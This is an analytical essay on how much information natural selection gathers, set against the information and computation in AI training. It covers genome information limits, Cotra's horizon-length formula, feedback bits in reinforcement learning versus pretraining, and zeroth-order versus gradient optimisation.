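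Worden counts information in an animal's traits, not in its DNA. If half a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all the eyes blue, the species gains one bit. Halving the spread of body weights also adds one bit. The limit can fail for short periods. If moles lost their eyes but kept the genes for making them, their descendants could regain eyes, and all the information in that complex organ, within a few generations. Worden acknowledges that his mathematics was not rigorous and might have missed some complication.

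Worden expects real rates to be well below the limit. He gives the example of a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in 10^12, so the organ has to evolve in steps. He assumes ten steps of 4 bits, each giving 2% more offspring. One animal in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance, and with a 2% advantage its type takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten steps take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Including the time it takes for useful variants to appear would lower the rate further.

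The example assumes that each step has to wait for the one before. If all ten improvements were useful on their own, they could spread at the same time, and sexual reproduction would bring them together in the same animals. Selection would then gather the 40 bits in about 130 generations, or about 0.3 bits per generation.

### Why sex might raise the limit

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay extended this idea with a model in which a genome is a row of G positions, each either right or wrong, and an animal's fitness is the number that are right. Every generation, the population doubles by breeding, and then the less fit half dies. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, in which each child receives a mixture of its parents' genomes, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

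A genome of G = 10^8 positions shows why. If the positions start at random, the average animal has 5 × 10^7 right, with a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. If the better half of the animals breed, these parents average 0.8 standard deviations, or about 4,000 right positions, above the population mean. Their children keep this gain. In an asexual population, the survivors' offspring are near-copies, so selection soon uses up the variation. With sex, two parents who are right in different places can have a child who is right in both, and the spread stays of the order of √G. Selection can therefore make a similar gain in the next generation.

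These 4,000 right positions count as only about half a bit towards the limit. Each position's chance of being right has risen from 50% to 50.004%, and half a bit is the resulting divergence from the random starting population, summed over all the positions. Further gains in the same direction add more bits. In 100 coin tosses, getting at least 55 heads scores 2.4 bits, at least 60 scores 5.1 and at least 65 scores 9.2, so each extra five heads adds more than the last five did. If recombination fully restores the spread in every generation, MacKay's population gets all G positions right after about 2√G generations. For 10^8 positions, that is 10^8 bits in 20,000 generations, an average of 5,000 bits per generation, so the one-bit limit does fail in this model, although not in the first generation.

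Worden's main objection is that fitness doesn't add up in this way. A protein's shape is not a sum of contributions from its amino acids, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme is missing. He argues that fitness is at least a product of many terms, so that one zero makes the whole product zero. But MacKay's model only needs to rank the animals, and a product ranks them in the same order as the sum of its terms' logarithms. The objection holds when a single fault is fatal, or when a change helps only in combination with others.

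Both situations occur in nature. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) note that many traits depend on a large number of genes with small effects, which is close to MacKay's assumption. His model therefore describes reasonably well how selection adjusts traits like body size, where many small changes help independently. It is much less convincing for a new organ whose parts are useless until they fit together.

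### Keeping information once it is there

Copying errors constantly damage DNA, so selection also has to preserve the information it has already gathered. Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information selection could maintain in a mammal's genome despite this damage. He began with the rule "one mutation, one death". On average, a slightly harmful mutation causes as many deaths as a lethal one, because a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 animals before it causes a death. Mammals make about one error per 10^8 DNA letters copied. If one bit of selection per generation can remove about one error, it can protect about 10^8 letters. At 2 bits each, that is 25 megabytes.

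Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it did not give the expected result. Each simulated pair had four offspring, and the better half of the population survived. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information selection could preserve was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, so a tenfold drop in the rate allowed a hundred times as much information instead of ten.

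Yudkowsky's *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that the argument for the 25-megabyte bound wrongly assumed that one death removes only one mutation. The animals that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average. If the average animal has M of them, the standard deviation is about √M, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 0.8√M. A genome of 3 × 10^9 letters acquires about 30 new errors per generation. Selection can keep up once 0.8√M reaches 30, when M is about 1,400. Under these assumptions, a population could preserve the whole human genome while its members carried an average of only about 1,400 harmful mutations each. Real selection is far less exact, but the calculation shows that the bound doesn't follow.

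The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised another problem in the comments. If selection chooses K bits and the rest of the genome is random, the chosen bits may come to depend on the random ones, and a biologist would then find far more than K bits doing something useful. Aaronson later accepted that Yudkowsky's bound concerned protection from copying errors, which this objection doesn't address. But the objection does affect any attempt to estimate from a genome how much selection has achieved in total, because a letter that selection now protects may have got there by chance.

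Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still held that species gain about one bit per generation, which he thought fitted the observed pace of evolution.

### Gaining and maintaining are separate limits

Hledík and colleagues imagine evolution running many times under identical conditions, both with and without selection. They measure the information selection gathers as the KL divergence between the two distributions of outcomes. If selection reliably produces the same DNA letter from run to run at each of n places, it has gathered 2n bits, while places where the letter varies between runs add nothing.

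They proved a general limit on the gain in information about the state of the population:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally animals reproduce. If half the population does all the breeding in equal shares, C is 1 bit. The early limits were roughly C, so this one is about N times higher.

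The factor of N comes from chance. A new variant in one member of an asexual population of 100 has a 1% chance of eventually taking over by luck alone. If only the carrier breeds, selection makes this certain in one generation, gaining 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6. A slight advantage raises the odds only a little, but at a far lower cost, because random changes in the variant's frequency account for most of its spread. In the limit of very weak selection, each unit of cost can gain up to N bits. No single gene gains much this way, but thousands of genes together can. The early calculations left out chance, and therefore this possibility.

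In an example for humans, Hledík and colleagues use an effective population size of 10^4, meaning that chance changes gene frequencies as fast as it would in an idealised population of that size. With k = 2 and C = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations. They think it unlikely that human evolution reached this limit, since some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

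For maintenance, they have results only for particular models, not a general limit. If selection is strong and the mutation rate is μ, each unit of cost maintains about ln 2/μ bits. At 10^-8 errors per letter, that is 7 × 10^7 bits, or 9 megabytes, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure. If selection is weak, each unit maintains about N/μ bits, where N is the population size. For a population of 10^4, that is 10^12 bits. The human genome could hold only 6 × 10^9 bits, so its size, or some other factor, would limit the information first.

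In one of their simulations, selection maintained information only weakly at each gene position. The population had 40 individuals with 1,000 positions each, and each good variant gave a 1% advantage. Selection maintained 88 bits in total, using only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. At 0.088 bits per position, the good variant was present about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time without selection. No single position reliably held the good variant, but the total number of good variants was far higher than chance would produce. Without recombination, the same amount of selection maintained less information.

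### What the human genome holds

We can check these rates against the human genome. It has about 3 × 10^9 letters, which could hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or the 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of Cotra's genome anchor. But selection has shaped only part of the genome. Hledík and colleagues put the share under detectable selection at less than 15%, citing a 2014 study by Rands and co-authors that found 8.2%. At 2 bits per letter, 8.2% of the genome holds about 5 × 10^8 bits, or 60 megabytes, which is more than twice Yudkowsky's bound.

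Biologists dispute how much of the rest matters. The ENCODE project, a large survey of the genome, reported in 2012 that much of it takes part in biochemical processes. Critics replied that biochemical activity doesn't show that selection has shaped a sequence. Hledík and colleagues suggest asking how much information each region holds instead of what share is functional. Regions under detectable selection probably hold less than 2 bits per letter, because other sequences would work equally well. Regions with no detectable selection could together still hold considerable information, spread over many weakly selected letters.

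If the 8.2% holds only one bit per letter, the total falls to 2.5 × 10^8 bits. If 15% of the genome holds the full 2 bits per letter, it rises to 9 × 10^8. A large contribution from weakly selected regions could raise it further, though not above 6 × 10^9 bits.

The middle figure of 5 × 10^8 bits is five times Kimura's total, and it exceeds what Haldane's pace would allow by a much larger factor. Worden estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations since brains evolved. At Haldane's pace of one change per 300 generations, selection would have fixed only about 330,000 letters one after another, less than 1% of the 2.5 × 10^8 letters in the constrained 8.2% of the genome.

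Several things could explain the gap. Recombination allows many changes to spread at the same time, and many probably did. Some of the information is older than animals, and single-celled ancestors had far more generations to gather it in. Aaronson's point also applies, since some letters may have spread by luck and become important only when later changes depended on them. By Hledík and colleagues' definition, such letters add little information if another run of evolution would have produced different ones. The constrained share of the genome may therefore overstate how much information selection gathered.

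The brain's share is harder to estimate, because many genes active in neurons are also active elsewhere in the body. Worden assumes for illustration that brain design gained a tenth of a bit per generation. Over 100 million generations, that gives 10^7 bits, just over a megabyte, which he treats as an approximate upper limit for any animal's brain. If instead a quarter of the 5 × 10^8 bits in the genome concerned the brain, the figure would be about 10^8 bits. The estimates differ because Worden assumes that the disputed speed limit holds.

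On Worden's assumptions, very little of this information is specific to humans. The human brain grew rapidly for about two million years, which is 100,000 generations of 20 years. (Worden gives 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long.) At a tenth of a bit per generation, the brain would have gained 10^4 bits in that time, a thousandth of his total. He concludes that the human brain is mostly a larger primate brain, with few new kinds of circuit.

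All these figures measure the information in the genome, which has to specify how to build a brain and how that brain learns. They don't include what the brain learns from experience. As Yudkowsky pointed out in the discussion of his post, a brain becomes more complex as it learns from its surroundings.

### Operations per retained bit

Dividing Cotra's estimate of evolution's computation by the information in the constrained part of the genome gives:

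10^41 FLOP ÷ (5 × 10^8 bits) = 2 × 10^32 FLOP per retained bit

With Worden's 10^7 bits for the brain, the ratio rises to 10^34 operations per bit. Either way, natural selection looks like an extremely weak search. All the animals that ever lived performed 10^41 operations, and the result in our species fits in about 60 megabytes. If a training method could gather equally useful bits for 10^20 FLOP each, it would need 5 × 10^28 FLOP in total. On this reading, 10^41 greatly overstates how much search it took to specify a human.

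However, the ratio compares the computation of all animals with the genome of one species. Most of that computation took place in worms, and much of the information selection gathered there is in worm genomes. The computation of the human line alone, about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, is a better match for the human genome. That gives 4 × 10^27 FLOP per bit, 50,000 times less than the ratio for all animals. This figure is too low if selection gathered much of the information in single-celled ancestors, because the FLOP total covers only ancestors with neurons and should be divided only by the bits gathered since neurons appeared.

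Counting trials does not give the number of bits either. A study of how much carbon photosynthesis has fixed since life began also estimated that 10^39 to 10^40 cells have ever lived. If each cell had been an independent random guess, picking the best of 10^40 would yield only 133 bits, enough to specify 67 letters of DNA. The genome holds millions of times more because each generation started from the successes of the last. If each cell had instead contributed one bit, the total would be 10^40 bits, more than 10^30 times what the human genome could store.

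Most of those cells were not separate trials in the search that led to humans. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, probably account for more of them than any other group. Trillions of cells can belong to one animal, so if the only outcome is whether the animal breeds, a whale provides no more information than a worm. The information gained depends on the number of successive generations, the size of the breeding population and the strength of selection, and the number of cells determines none of these.

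### Retained bits or selection spent

The count of retained bits also leaves out selection that had no lasting effect on the genome. Yudkowsky called it a truism among biologists that most selection preserves existing information. At 10^-8 errors per letter per generation, each constrained letter in a single line of descent mutates about once in 100 million generations. Selection had to remove nearly all of these errors. At 2 bits per letter, removing them adds another 5 × 10^8 bits, about as much as the genome retains.

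Arms races between species can use far more bits. When foxes get faster, selection favours faster hares, which in turn favours faster foxes. New adaptations can overwrite old ones, so the genome doesn't record every round, and when a species dies out, whatever was unique to it is lost. As a rough estimate, if a million animal species existed at any one time, and each gained one bit per generation with one generation a year, selection would have gathered 6 × 10^14 bits over 600 million years, about a million times what the human genome retains.

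| What the ratio compares | FLOP | Bits | FLOP per bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All animals, brain design on Worden's limit | 10^41 | 10^7 | 10^34 |
| All animals, constrained part of the human genome | 10^41 | 5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Human line, constrained part of the human genome | 2 × 10^36 | 5 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^27 |
| All animals, selection in a million species | 10^41 | 6 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^26 |

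Which ratio to use depends on how much of evolution's work engineers would have to repeat. They can skip the removal of harmful mutations, since a computer can copy a network's parameters without errors building up. Whether they can also skip the arms races between species is less clear. If competition with other animals was what made better brains worth having, a re-run might need those competitors, even though the human genome holds almost none of the bits that selection gathered in them. But if engineers can set tasks that reward intelligence directly, most of the 6 × 10^14 bits are unnecessary, and the retained total of 5 × 10^8 bits or less better indicates how much a search has to find.

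## How often a search gets feedback, and how much each evaluation tells it

The computation a search needs to find a given number of bits depends on how long each evaluation takes and how much information the result gives. An evaluation is one trial of a candidate and its score. In natural selection, an evaluation takes an animal's whole life, from days for a worm to decades for a person, and the score depends heavily on luck. A language model in training gets a score for every token, the word or part of a word that it processes in one step.

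### Horizon length in Cotra's formula

Cotra's neural network anchors account for the wait for feedback through the effective horizon length, H, the experience needed to tell whether a small change was an improvement. With the number of horizons written out as K × P^α, her formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second and P is the number of parameters.

Cotra applied the formula to a model that could master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. People need a few hours of play to get good at a new game, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with an F of 10^11 and 3 × 10^9 parameters. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8:

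number of horizons = 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 = 6.5 × 10^10

training FLOP = 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^25

The calculation she wrote out uses 10^11 as the number of parameters, which would give 4 × 10^26, but her answer of 2 × 10^25 is correct for 3 × 10^9 parameters. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons, using her optimistic 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

| Horizon | Training FLOP | Cost |
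| --- | --- | --- |
| One second | 6 × 10^21 | $65,000 |
| One hour | 2 × 10^25 | $200 million |
| One year | 2 × 10^29 | $2 trillion |

She thought the $200 million price explained why nobody had trained such a model. She also used the example to argue against her own genome anchor. If the model needed only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, and one hour of play per parameter, training would cost $2 million to $3 million. Researchers had tried without success to build models that learn this way, which she took as substantial evidence against the compact version.

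### Why a generation was the default

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly gradient descent learns. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. A transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and Cotra doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that does this. She expected them to use gradient descent to find a model that has its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning.

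She thought natural selection had found such a way of learning over hundreds of millions of generations. An animal that learns slightly faster than its siblings finds more food and avoids more predators over months or years, but selection acts only on the offspring that result. So if engineers have to search for the same ability, the "naive" guess is that they must wait a generation to find out which of two similar models learns better.

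She also gave reasons why the wait could be much shorter. People can judge an action before its consequences arrive, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then train on the decision itself. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned in roughly this way. Some skills extend without further training, as when a model learns the rules of addition from short numbers and applies them to long ones. When an action takes years to play out, the model may only need to run at the start, and simulating the rest may take little computation.

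Long-horizon skills may also be simple. Cotra imagines a simulated body that must learn to control its limbs, which it can practise at every step, and also learn that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Suppose it needs a million examples to learn to walk and ten to learn which way to go. The average horizon is then:

(10^6 × 1 + 10 × 10^4) ÷ (10^6 + 10) ≈ 1.1 steps

OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 may be a real case. Its horizon was about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, and it still beat strong players because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

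### Averaging over mixed horizons

Most tasks mix skills that develop over different lengths of time. One of three views Cotra had heard on how to average these horizons is that short ones dominate, because predicting what comes next teaches a model nearly everything and other skills then need only a little extra training. Another is that a fixed share of the data must have a long horizon. If that share is 1% and the horizon is a year, the average is at least 3.65 days, however short the other horizons are.

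The remaining view is that the data thins out as horizons lengthen. A fraction q of the training examples goes to the shortest horizon, a fraction q of what is left goes to the next, and so on. Cotra's horizons run from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years). With q at 0.2, the average horizon is 4.4 years, and with q at 0.8 it is 15 minutes. Her figures come out exactly if each horizon is ten times the last and the longest takes all the remaining data:

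q = 0.2: average ≈ 0.8^9 × 10^9 + 4 × 10^6 = 1.4 × 10^8 seconds

q = 0.8: average ≈ 0.2^9 × 10^9 + 409 = 921 seconds

Changing q therefore changes the training requirement by a factor of 150,000. Even in the 15-minute case, more than half of the average comes from the 32-year examples, though just one example in two million is that long. Without them, the average would be about seven minutes. Nobody knows q for any real task, and Cotra was unsure which of the three views was right.

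### A test with handwritten digits

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested whether the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the horizon. They trained small networks to label handwritten digits, with a reward for each correct label. They then made the task harder by changing how the training algorithm assigned credit. With a horizon of h, it credited each label with roughly the next h rewards. Only the first of these depended on that label, so the others added noise.

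They showed that the noise in the gradient is approximately:

noise = A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

A is the noise inherent in the task and B is the noise from crediting the wrong labels. The bracket is zero at h = 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when h is large. Averaging over c times as many examples cancels c times as much noise, so the data needed should also have a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon. The number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy fit this pattern closely for horizons up to 256, though less closely for short horizons and large networks.

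This supports Cotra's formula only for long horizons. Suppose A is 100 times B. Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 10 raises the data requirement by 8%, while her formula multiplies it by ten. Lengthening it from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the requirement by about nine, close to her formula's ten. Hilton and colleagues could not say whether the fixed part is small enough to ignore in any realistic task. Their digits were also independent of one another, so the networks never had to explore to learn what earns a reward. Real tasks with long horizons usually require exploration, which could raise the data requirement well above what either formula gives.

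### Bits per token, per episode and per life

The horizon measures how long feedback takes. The amount of information in the feedback depends on how uncertain the result was beforehand. If a model passes a test with probability p, learning whether it passed gives at most:

bits = −p × log2 p − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.08 bits when it is 1%, and 0.00002 bits when it is one in a million.

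Reinforcement learning for language models often uses this kind of result. The model writes a long answer, called an episode, and a checker marks it right or wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why a model learns so little from each mark under policy gradients, the most common method. The method computes which change to the parameters would make the answer more likely, then multiplies that change by a number that depends on the reward. The model alone determines the direction of the change, so only the number carries information about the task. If the number has two possible values, it carries at most one bit.

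In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. At no more than one bit per attempt, it received at most 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. Its maximum was therefore 5.3 million bits, about a hundredth of the 5 × 10^8 bits in the constrained part of the human genome. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients, since a method that also trained the model to predict its surroundings could extract more from each attempt.

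Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, supplies far more information than reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares the two. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that the next token still provides about 3 bits once a model can guess most of it. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single bit, and an agent working on a long software task may write a million. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information per hour of computing by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

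His own inputs give a somewhat larger factor, 30,000 for the shorter episodes and 3 million for the longer ones. A factor of 1,000 would need episodes of only about 300 tokens. To check the 3 bits, he assumes that GPT-4 has 10^12 parameters, each with about 30 bits of storage, and 10^13 tokens of training data, which gives 3 bits per token. This check is weaker than it seems, because Thinking Machines Lab cites experiments in which networks stored only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate GPT-4 would have kept 0.2 bits per token, which is still 200,000 times the most that a million-token episode can provide per token.

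The same comparison works for animals. The table uses Ord's figure for GPT-4's size and the usual 6 FLOP per parameter to process a token and learn from it. For animals, it counts only the nervous system's computation, using Cotra's rates.

| One evaluation | FLOP | Most information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A nematode's generation (about four days) | 3 × 10^9 | 1 bit |
| One token of pretraining | 6 × 10^12 | about 3 bits |
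| A 10,000-token episode | 6 × 10^16 | 1 bit |
| A million-token episode | 6 × 10^18 | 1 bit |
| A human generation (20 years) | 6 × 10^23 | 1 bit |

Whether an animal breeds provides at most one bit of information, although the exact number of offspring could add a little. By this count, a worm's life is an evaluation that takes much less compute than a token of pretraining, and a human life takes by far the most. However, one bit is the maximum for a worm, and almost all of it reflects luck.

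### Fewer bits, better aimed

Reinforcement learning often takes a model from rarely completing a task to nearly always completing it within a few thousand steps, even though its rewards carry so little information that it might be expected to barely work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes this to the fact that a reward concerns only success at the task, while most of the information in text concerns details of wording that don't affect success. The essay's best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than training it on a single mark for each answer, even though imitation gives a signal at every token.

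In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured how little information a model needs to take in. They froze a language model with about 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits). Reinforcement learning on 7,500 school mathematics problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training the 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions instead raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a solution can't tell which features matter, so it has to store the irrelevant ones too.

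The size of the gain depends on the untrained model's score. A table in the same paper puts that score at 88%, a figure taken from earlier work, which would leave little room for improvement. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six sets of problems, average accuracy rose from 40% to 50% with 13 trained numbers and to 55% when all the parameters could change, so training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all of them. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case the 208 bits mostly brought out an ability it already had.

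That is also the main limit on reinforcement learning. A model that never succeeds gets the same mark every time and learns nothing. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that a few bits of relevant feedback are enough only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour, and that learning language from scratch this way would take far too many. Programs that learned Atari games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play for the same reason. The one bit is also not always relevant, since an answer can fail because the model didn't put it in the required box.

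Ord also thinks the type of information matters. He expects reinforcement learning to produce great depth in the tasks it trains on, but less of the breadth that came from pretraining on everything people have written. So a count of bits received is little use for comparing searches unless we also know what the bits are about and how much information the learner already had.

### Selection against noise

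Luck affects an animal's survival far more than most genetic differences do. Suppose half of all young survive to breed, and a genetic variant raises its carriers' chance to 50.5%, a 1% relative advantage. To be fairly confident that the variant helps (a difference of two standard errors), we would have to follow about 80,000 carriers and 80,000 non-carriers. Taken literally, Cotra's definition would make selection's horizon for this variant 160,000 lifetimes instead of one. But learning from text is noisy too, and the constants in her formula come from existing training runs, so they already allow for some noise. So generation time is too short a horizon only if survival is a noisier score than the ones used in those runs.

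In a real population, chance also changes how common a variant is from one generation to the next, which geneticists call drift. Drift is stronger in small populations. According to *GTDrift*, a database for studying the effects of drift, a variant behaves as if it made no difference when its advantage times the effective population size is below 1. The smallest advantage that selection can reliably favour is therefore about one divided by the effective population size. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists population sizes for several species, and its human figure is the one Hledík and colleagues used.

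| Species | Effective population size | Smallest effective advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *E. coli* | 4 × 10^8 | 2.5 × 10^-9 |
| Baker's yeast | 10^7 | 10^-7 |
| Fruit fly | 10^6 | 10^-6 |
| Mouse | 10^5 | 10^-5 |
| Human | 10^4 | 10^-4 |

The change at the threshold is gradual. In the standard model, a new variant with no effect has a one in 10,000 chance of taking over a population of 10,000. An advantage of 0.001%, a tenth of the threshold, raises that chance by only 10%. An advantage of 0.1%, ten times the threshold, raises it to one in 500. Even then, the variant is nearly always lost by chance, so a useful mutation usually has to arise many times before it spreads.

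Drift may explain why vertebrates make more copying errors than single-celled organisms with huge populations. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal species?* reports that mutation rates per DNA letter differ by two to three orders of magnitude between the two groups. On one theory, a gene that causes a few extra errors does too little harm for selection to remove it from a small population. The yeast study disputes this because, in every species it examined, mutation rates were well above the level the theory predicts, and in yeast they were more than 3,000 times above it. The threshold for selection holds whether or not this theory of mutation rates is right.

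Animals with large brains tend to have small populations, so selection was relatively insensitive to small improvements in their brains. Given the figure for human population size, a change to the brain that added less than one surviving child per 10,000 would have spread or vanished mostly by chance. Engineers can reduce noise by averaging over more examples before each change to a model. They can also choose how many to use at each stage of training, whereas a species can't enlarge its population when the remaining improvements become small.

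### Learning within a lifetime

Evolution also produced a second search, in which an animal's brain adjusts itself throughout its life. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that this inner search is vastly faster than selection. If a brain makes two adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for each step of selection:

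2 per second × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^9

In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture preserves some of what people learn. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. He uses this to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly while brains hardly changed.

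The calculation assumes that one adjustment in a brain gathers at least as much lasting information as one generation of selection. Pope thinks it probably gathers more, because brains probably use a better learning method. But many adjustments repeat or undo earlier ones, and people in the same generation mostly learn the same things. A generation of selection may gather up to 600 bits in Hledík and colleagues' example for humans. If an adjustment gathered one bit and selection reached that limit, culture's lead would shrink from 100,000 times to about 200 times. The inner search would still be much faster, but it would be far less certain by how much.

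Pope concludes that evolution is a poor guide to AI training because developers put most of their computation into a single large model and keep what it learns. They don't run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the design. He points to a meta-learning method, with one search inside another, that used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner search. Later work removed almost all of that computation and got about the same performance. Steven Byrnes made a related case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, so he compares a training run to one lifetime of learning, and evolution to the research that produced the algorithm.

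If Pope and Byrnes are right, engineers needn't repeat most of the computation in Cotra's 10^41 FLOP. That total includes the learning every animal did during its life, most of which was lost when it died. Cotra, unlike them, assumes that people can't write a good enough learning algorithm and that training will have to search for one, as natural selection did, which is why she uses long horizons.

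The slow learning she cites is only partly due to the algorithm. Hilton and colleagues estimated that a person needs 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to play as well as a very large network would after 5 billion interactions, which makes the person 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. But the person already understands objects, movement and opponents, while the network has to learn them from scratch. Hilton and colleagues expected the gap to be smaller for pretrained models.

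A reader of Pope's essay raised a different objection. Culture may explain how people first came to pass on knowledge, but human abilities jumped again once enough such people lived together. The reader suspected that this second jump had more to do with intelligence in general than with how evolution works. If so, something similar could happen with AI.

### METR's time horizon and the training of recent models

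The research organisation METR uses "horizon" differently. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. This describes what a model can do after training, whereas Cotra's horizon describes how long training must wait for useful feedback. A model that learned entirely from next-token prediction, with feedback at every token, could still complete a task that takes a person an hour. The two horizons are easy to confuse because both are measured in time, and AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea of AI horizons back to Cotra's report.

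*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* merges the two. It describes Cotra's horizon as the length of time over which an AI has to plan. It treats her short-horizon anchor as ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and says they are progressing through tasks that take hours and are close to those that take a day. But if models reached that level mainly through short-horizon training, their progress supports the short-horizon anchor.

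The short-horizon anchor also hasn't been fully tested. Its median estimate is that transformative AI would take about 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The same retrospective estimates that GPT-3's training took about 10^23 FLOP and that effective compute, which includes better algorithms, has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. Six years of growth at that rate from GPT-3 gives about 10^29 FLOP, a hundredth of the anchor's median.

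Training since 2020 is better evidence about the horizons that models need. At the reading speed Cotra used for GPT-3, about three tokens a second, a 10,000-token episode lasts just under an hour and a million-token episode about four days. Both fall within her medium range of 17 minutes to a week and a half. But such episodes can be a small part of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes, at 12,000 tokens each, come to 6 × 10^10 tokens. Adding them to the 10^13 tokens of pretraining that Ord gives for GPT-4 would raise the average horizon by less than 1%. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so its share of training has presumably grown.

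This pattern fits the view that short-horizon training teaches most of what a model needs and longer feedback then refines it. Models can now complete tasks that take people hours, although nobody trained them on billions of year-long episodes. The pattern is weaker evidence about learning an unfamiliar job over months, the ability that led Cotra to choose long horizons. Training that ability directly, with one pass-or-fail result at the end of each month-long project, would provide at most one bit of information a month from each copy of the model.

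## Comparing natural selection with gradient descent

Because natural selection uses only a score and gradient descent uses a gradient, converting evolution's computation into training computation requires knowing how many score-only evaluations are worth one gradient. In theory, one gradient can be worth as many evaluations as the model has parameters. Recent experiments with large language models suggest the number is far lower, although gradient descent had already done most of the training in those models.

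### The worst case for a million parameters

Suppose a network consists of a single 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, so it has a million parameters. Someone who could only run the network and read its score could recover the gradient by nudging one parameter at a time. That would take a million evaluations, plus one for the unchanged network. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, gets the same million numbers with about as much computation as three evaluations.

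Evolution strategies are algorithms that nudge all the parameters at once, in random directions, and then move towards the variants that scored better:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of (relative score × random change)

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, derived how far this average strays from the true gradient. Their formula applies when the algorithm tests each direction both forwards and backwards, and the score changes almost in a straight line over such small distances:

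squared error ÷ squared length of the gradient = (parameters + 1) ÷ directions tried

With a million parameters and 30 directions, the squared error is about 33,000 times the squared length of the gradient. The average still leans slightly towards improvement. If the loss is shaped like a bowl that curves equally in every direction, and the algorithm uses the best step size, it follows that:

progress compared with a gradient step = directions ÷ (directions + parameters + 1)

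| Directions tried | Evaluations | Progress compared with a gradient step | Evaluations to match one gradient step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 60 | 0.003% | 2 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 million |
| 1 million | 2 million | 50% | 4 million |
| 10 million | 20 million | 91% | 22 million |

A small population is no less efficient in total, because it takes tiny steps that each need few evaluations. Whatever the population size, matching one gradient step takes at least 2 million evaluations, or about 700,000 times the computation. Earlier general results by Nesterov and Spokoiny, and by Duchi and colleagues, also showed that working without gradients multiplies the work required by up to roughly the number of parameters.

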